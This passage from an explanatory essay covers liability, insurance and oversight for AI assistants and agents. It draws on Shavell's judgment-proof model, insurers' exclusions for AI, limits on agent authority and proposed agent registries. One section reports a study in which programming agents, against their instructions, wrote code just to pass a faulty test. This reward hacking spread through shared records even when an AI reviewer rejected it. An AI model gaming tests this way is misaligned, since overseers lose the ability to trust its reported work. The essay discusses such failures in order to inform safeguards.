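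The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law whose duties take effect in stages, deals with part of this problem. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as hiring software, so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* quotes a further requirement, that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

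The power to override and stop a system is valuable, and Elish's operators would have benefited from a rule requiring them to be able to understand what the system is doing. Awareness is a weaker safeguard, since the doctors in the ChatGPT trial had taken a course on AI and the programmers knew that their checks were incomplete. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch, and it does not apply to most customer-service chatbots, because the Act does not class them as high-risk.

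### Keeping a record of mistakes

Because a user's correction does not change the model, the business has to keep its own record of errors. If the company that advises tenants learns that its assistant told someone 28 days instead of 14, it can record the question, the reply, the correct answer and the model version. It can then ask every later version the same question before customers use it.

Replies vary, so a new version would get five attempts at each recorded mistake. With 300 mistakes, it would produce 1,500 answers, which would take an employee 25 hours to mark at one a minute. Software could mark most answers about deadlines and prices almost immediately, because the right answer is a number.

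Businesses can do all this now, and some already must keep part of the record. Utah requires Doctronic to log every decision, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and the Dutch regulators expect organisations, in draft guidance, to test their chatbots regularly. None of these rules expressly requires a business to turn each known mistake into a test.

A shared record of errors would go further, because one company's discovery could protect another's customers. Damien Charlotin's database partly does this for invented court cases, but only after a judge has noticed them. Businesses have reasons to keep their errors private, since a published mistake could help a claimant prove that the business knew about it, and customers' questions can be sensitive. They could reduce the privacy risk by publishing the corrected point and the model version without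 the conversation.

Passing the old tests does not prove that a new version is safe. If a developer trains a model on the 300 recorded questions, the model may answer all of them correctly and still get a new one wrong. A careful business would therefore keep some questions private and write new ones for each version.

### A defendant with nothing to lose

Economists call a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Suppose someone with assets of $10,000 does something that could cause $1,000,000 of harm. A court can take only the $10,000, so this person has no more reason to be careful than if the possible harm were $10,000. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point prevents $10,000 of harm on average, but it saves this person only $100. If the precaution costs $500, a person who cares only about money will not take it.

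In the model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a party spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*, so the total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a party with assets *y* that is liable for any harm it causes will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)min(*y*, *h*), so it takes too little care whenever *y* is smaller than *h*. It takes none if *y* is low enough, and an AI assistant's *y* is zero.

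Liability therefore has to fall on a developer or deployer. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses the theory that it should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. For a fault in the model, that is usually the developer, because users may be unable to detect the fault and cannot correct it. A deployer is better placed to choose a suitable assistant and supervise it, and US law already holds principals liable for carelessly choosing or supervising human agents. Developers can reply that they do not know how every customer will use their model. That is a good argument for dividing the liability by contract, provided the injured person can still claim from somebody who can pay.

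A small developer may be almost as judgment-proof as its software. A start-up with $200,000 has no more to lose from a fault that harms 10,000 people than from one that harms a few hundred. The law could require such companies to carry insurance, as it does for drivers.

Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so the person has to weigh much more of the risk when deciding whether to go ahead.

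How insurance affects care depends on what the insurer can observe. If the person reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points and the insurer can see it, the premium falls by $500, whereas without insurance the same effort would save only $100. If the insurer cannot see it, the premium stays the same and the person generally has less reason to be careful than without insurance.

An insurer can verify that a law firm's AI assistant searches a real case database or that a shop's payment system blocks late refunds, but it cannot easily tell how closely a solicitor reads the fortieth document of the day. Insurance is therefore likely to encourage technical limits more than attentive human review.

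### Insurers are excluding AI

Compulsory insurance for AI assistants is mostly a proposal, and many insurers are moving away from covering AI losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses involving AI because they did not mention it, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.

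The exclusions for generative AI are worded broadly. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any trained system able to create "content or responses". Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, gives an example from a law firm's paper in which a company uses AI to investigate workplace accidents and the output contributes to a worker's injury. The insurer might refuse to pay, even though the company never sold or built any AI. Jones Day (2026) describes another insurer's exclusion, which is called "absolute".

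Rosanes reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026. These records do not show how many businesses have lost cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports a lawyer's statement in July that insurers were still evaluating their options. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in August no insurance product approved by state regulators replaced the excluded cover. Doctronic's malpractice policy suggests that some companies can still arrange special cover.

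Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a fault in one model can produce thousands of similar claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100,000 and will rarely pay twice that. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a single fault hits them all, the average cost is still $100,000, but the insurer owes $10 million in a year when the fault occurs.

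The gap may eventually close. Lyons recalls that insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies about twenty years ago and then built a large market in separate cyber insurance. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A broker benefits from selling more cover, but policyholders have the same complaint.

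If a legislature required full insurance now, many small firms might be unable to buy it. Shavell argues that insurance requirements in general can exclude people with few assets whose activity does more good than harm, and concludes that the best minimum may be lower than the full possible loss. A lower minimum would leave some victims of a large failure without full compensation.

### Limits on what an assistant may do

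Because an assistant's competence is uneven, granting authority task by task is safer. Garfield's assistant may draft a debt claim but may not propose case law, and Doctronic's system may renew a prescription but may not change the dose. These limits make the systems somewhat less convenient, but they work even when no one is supervising them.

Businesses already supervise many AI agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

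The amount of review a system needs can be hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another study in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks. A system that is unsure about the tasks it gets wrong takes less work to supervise than one whose errors could be anywhere, so a buyer should ask about the review a system needs as well as its accuracy.

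Human approval is most useful before steps that are hard to reverse, such as paying a stranger, filing a court document, deleting records or sending confidential information. An assistant that asks about everything will probably get careless approvals. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users and heard of people approving commands without examining them. If an AI agent takes 200 steps to arrange a trip and only three commit the user's money, the user should have to approve those three, with the date, price and refund terms in view.

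The person who approves also needs a real option to refuse. If the assistant asks for approval one minute before a filing deadline, refusing may do more harm than approving. The deployer can prevent this by setting an earlier deadline for the assistant's work.

### Faults in many copies

To find a shared fault, somebody has to compare reports that look unrelated. A tenant who misses a deadline may blame herself, but 20 similar complaints to different advice companies would suggest a fault in the model. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and Doctronic reports to Utah every month. No comparable duty covers most ordinary assistants, so their developers may learn of an error only if users or deployers choose to report it.

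Correcting every copy of a model does not help a tenant who has already written its bad advice, "28 days", in her diary. A proper recall would also mean searching the logs for everyone who received the advice and telling them. The company can do that only if it kept the conversations and knows how to reach the users, and keeping that information conflicts to some degree with protecting their privacy.

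Having AI check AI is an obvious way to save labour. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. Different models therefore miss different errors, though Litvak did not measure false alarms. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), a combination of fixed checks and an AI reviewer stopped 64 of 65 planted defects in scientific code. The models tried as reviewers wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes, and the one the researchers chose found the most defects but also made the most false rejections.

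Giving an AI reviewer more explanation does not always make it better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI models about compliance tasks and found that elaborate records of how the work was done led some models to confidently reject correct work. A person then has to sort the good work from the bad again, which uses up some of the labour the AI reviewer was meant to save.

AI agents can also learn bad habits from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code just to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted,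 compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating spread among the agents even when a reviewer caught it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. One likely reason is that the record still showed them how. A business that lets assistants consult past work should therefore remove faulty documents as well as mark them wrong.

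Early warnings worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning about the faulty test, and two after a second warning. A warning was much weaker once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated. Starting afresh also helped, so an assistant's limited memory is an advantage here. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The figure was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes.

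Many of these results come from a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may be very different in legal or medical work. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid gives a strong reason to test AI agents together if they will work together, because tests of each agent alone would have missed most of the cheating.

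### Knowing whose agent it is

Incident reports, recalls and lawsuits all depend on knowing which AI agent did something and who is responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues explain that current technical systems can establish that an AI agent exists and had permission to enter a computer system, but not which person or company is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was legally valid. A shop that receives a strange order may know that a genuine AI agent placed it but not know whom to sue.

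Blycha and colleagues propose that an independent registry link each AI agent to an identified legal person. The agent's legal limits would be written so that computers could check them before each action, and the responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority. In 2025, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh also discussed registering AI agents.

Logs and technical identifiers are already in use, but this combined scheme is a proposal, and the paper describing it lists testing in practice among the open questions. Developers and deployers would have to keep the entries up to date, and other businesses would have to turn unregistered agents away. That could exclude hobbyists and small companies, or give a large retailer another excuse to block a rival's assistant. A less burdensome first step would be to require registration only for AI agents that can spend money, sign contracts or change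 other people's records.

Registering an AI agent would identify a defendant, but it would not make the agent safer or ensure that the defendant could pay. A government could address the risk of non-payment by requiring proof of insurance before registration, as many US states do with cars, but only if insurers are willing to sell the cover.
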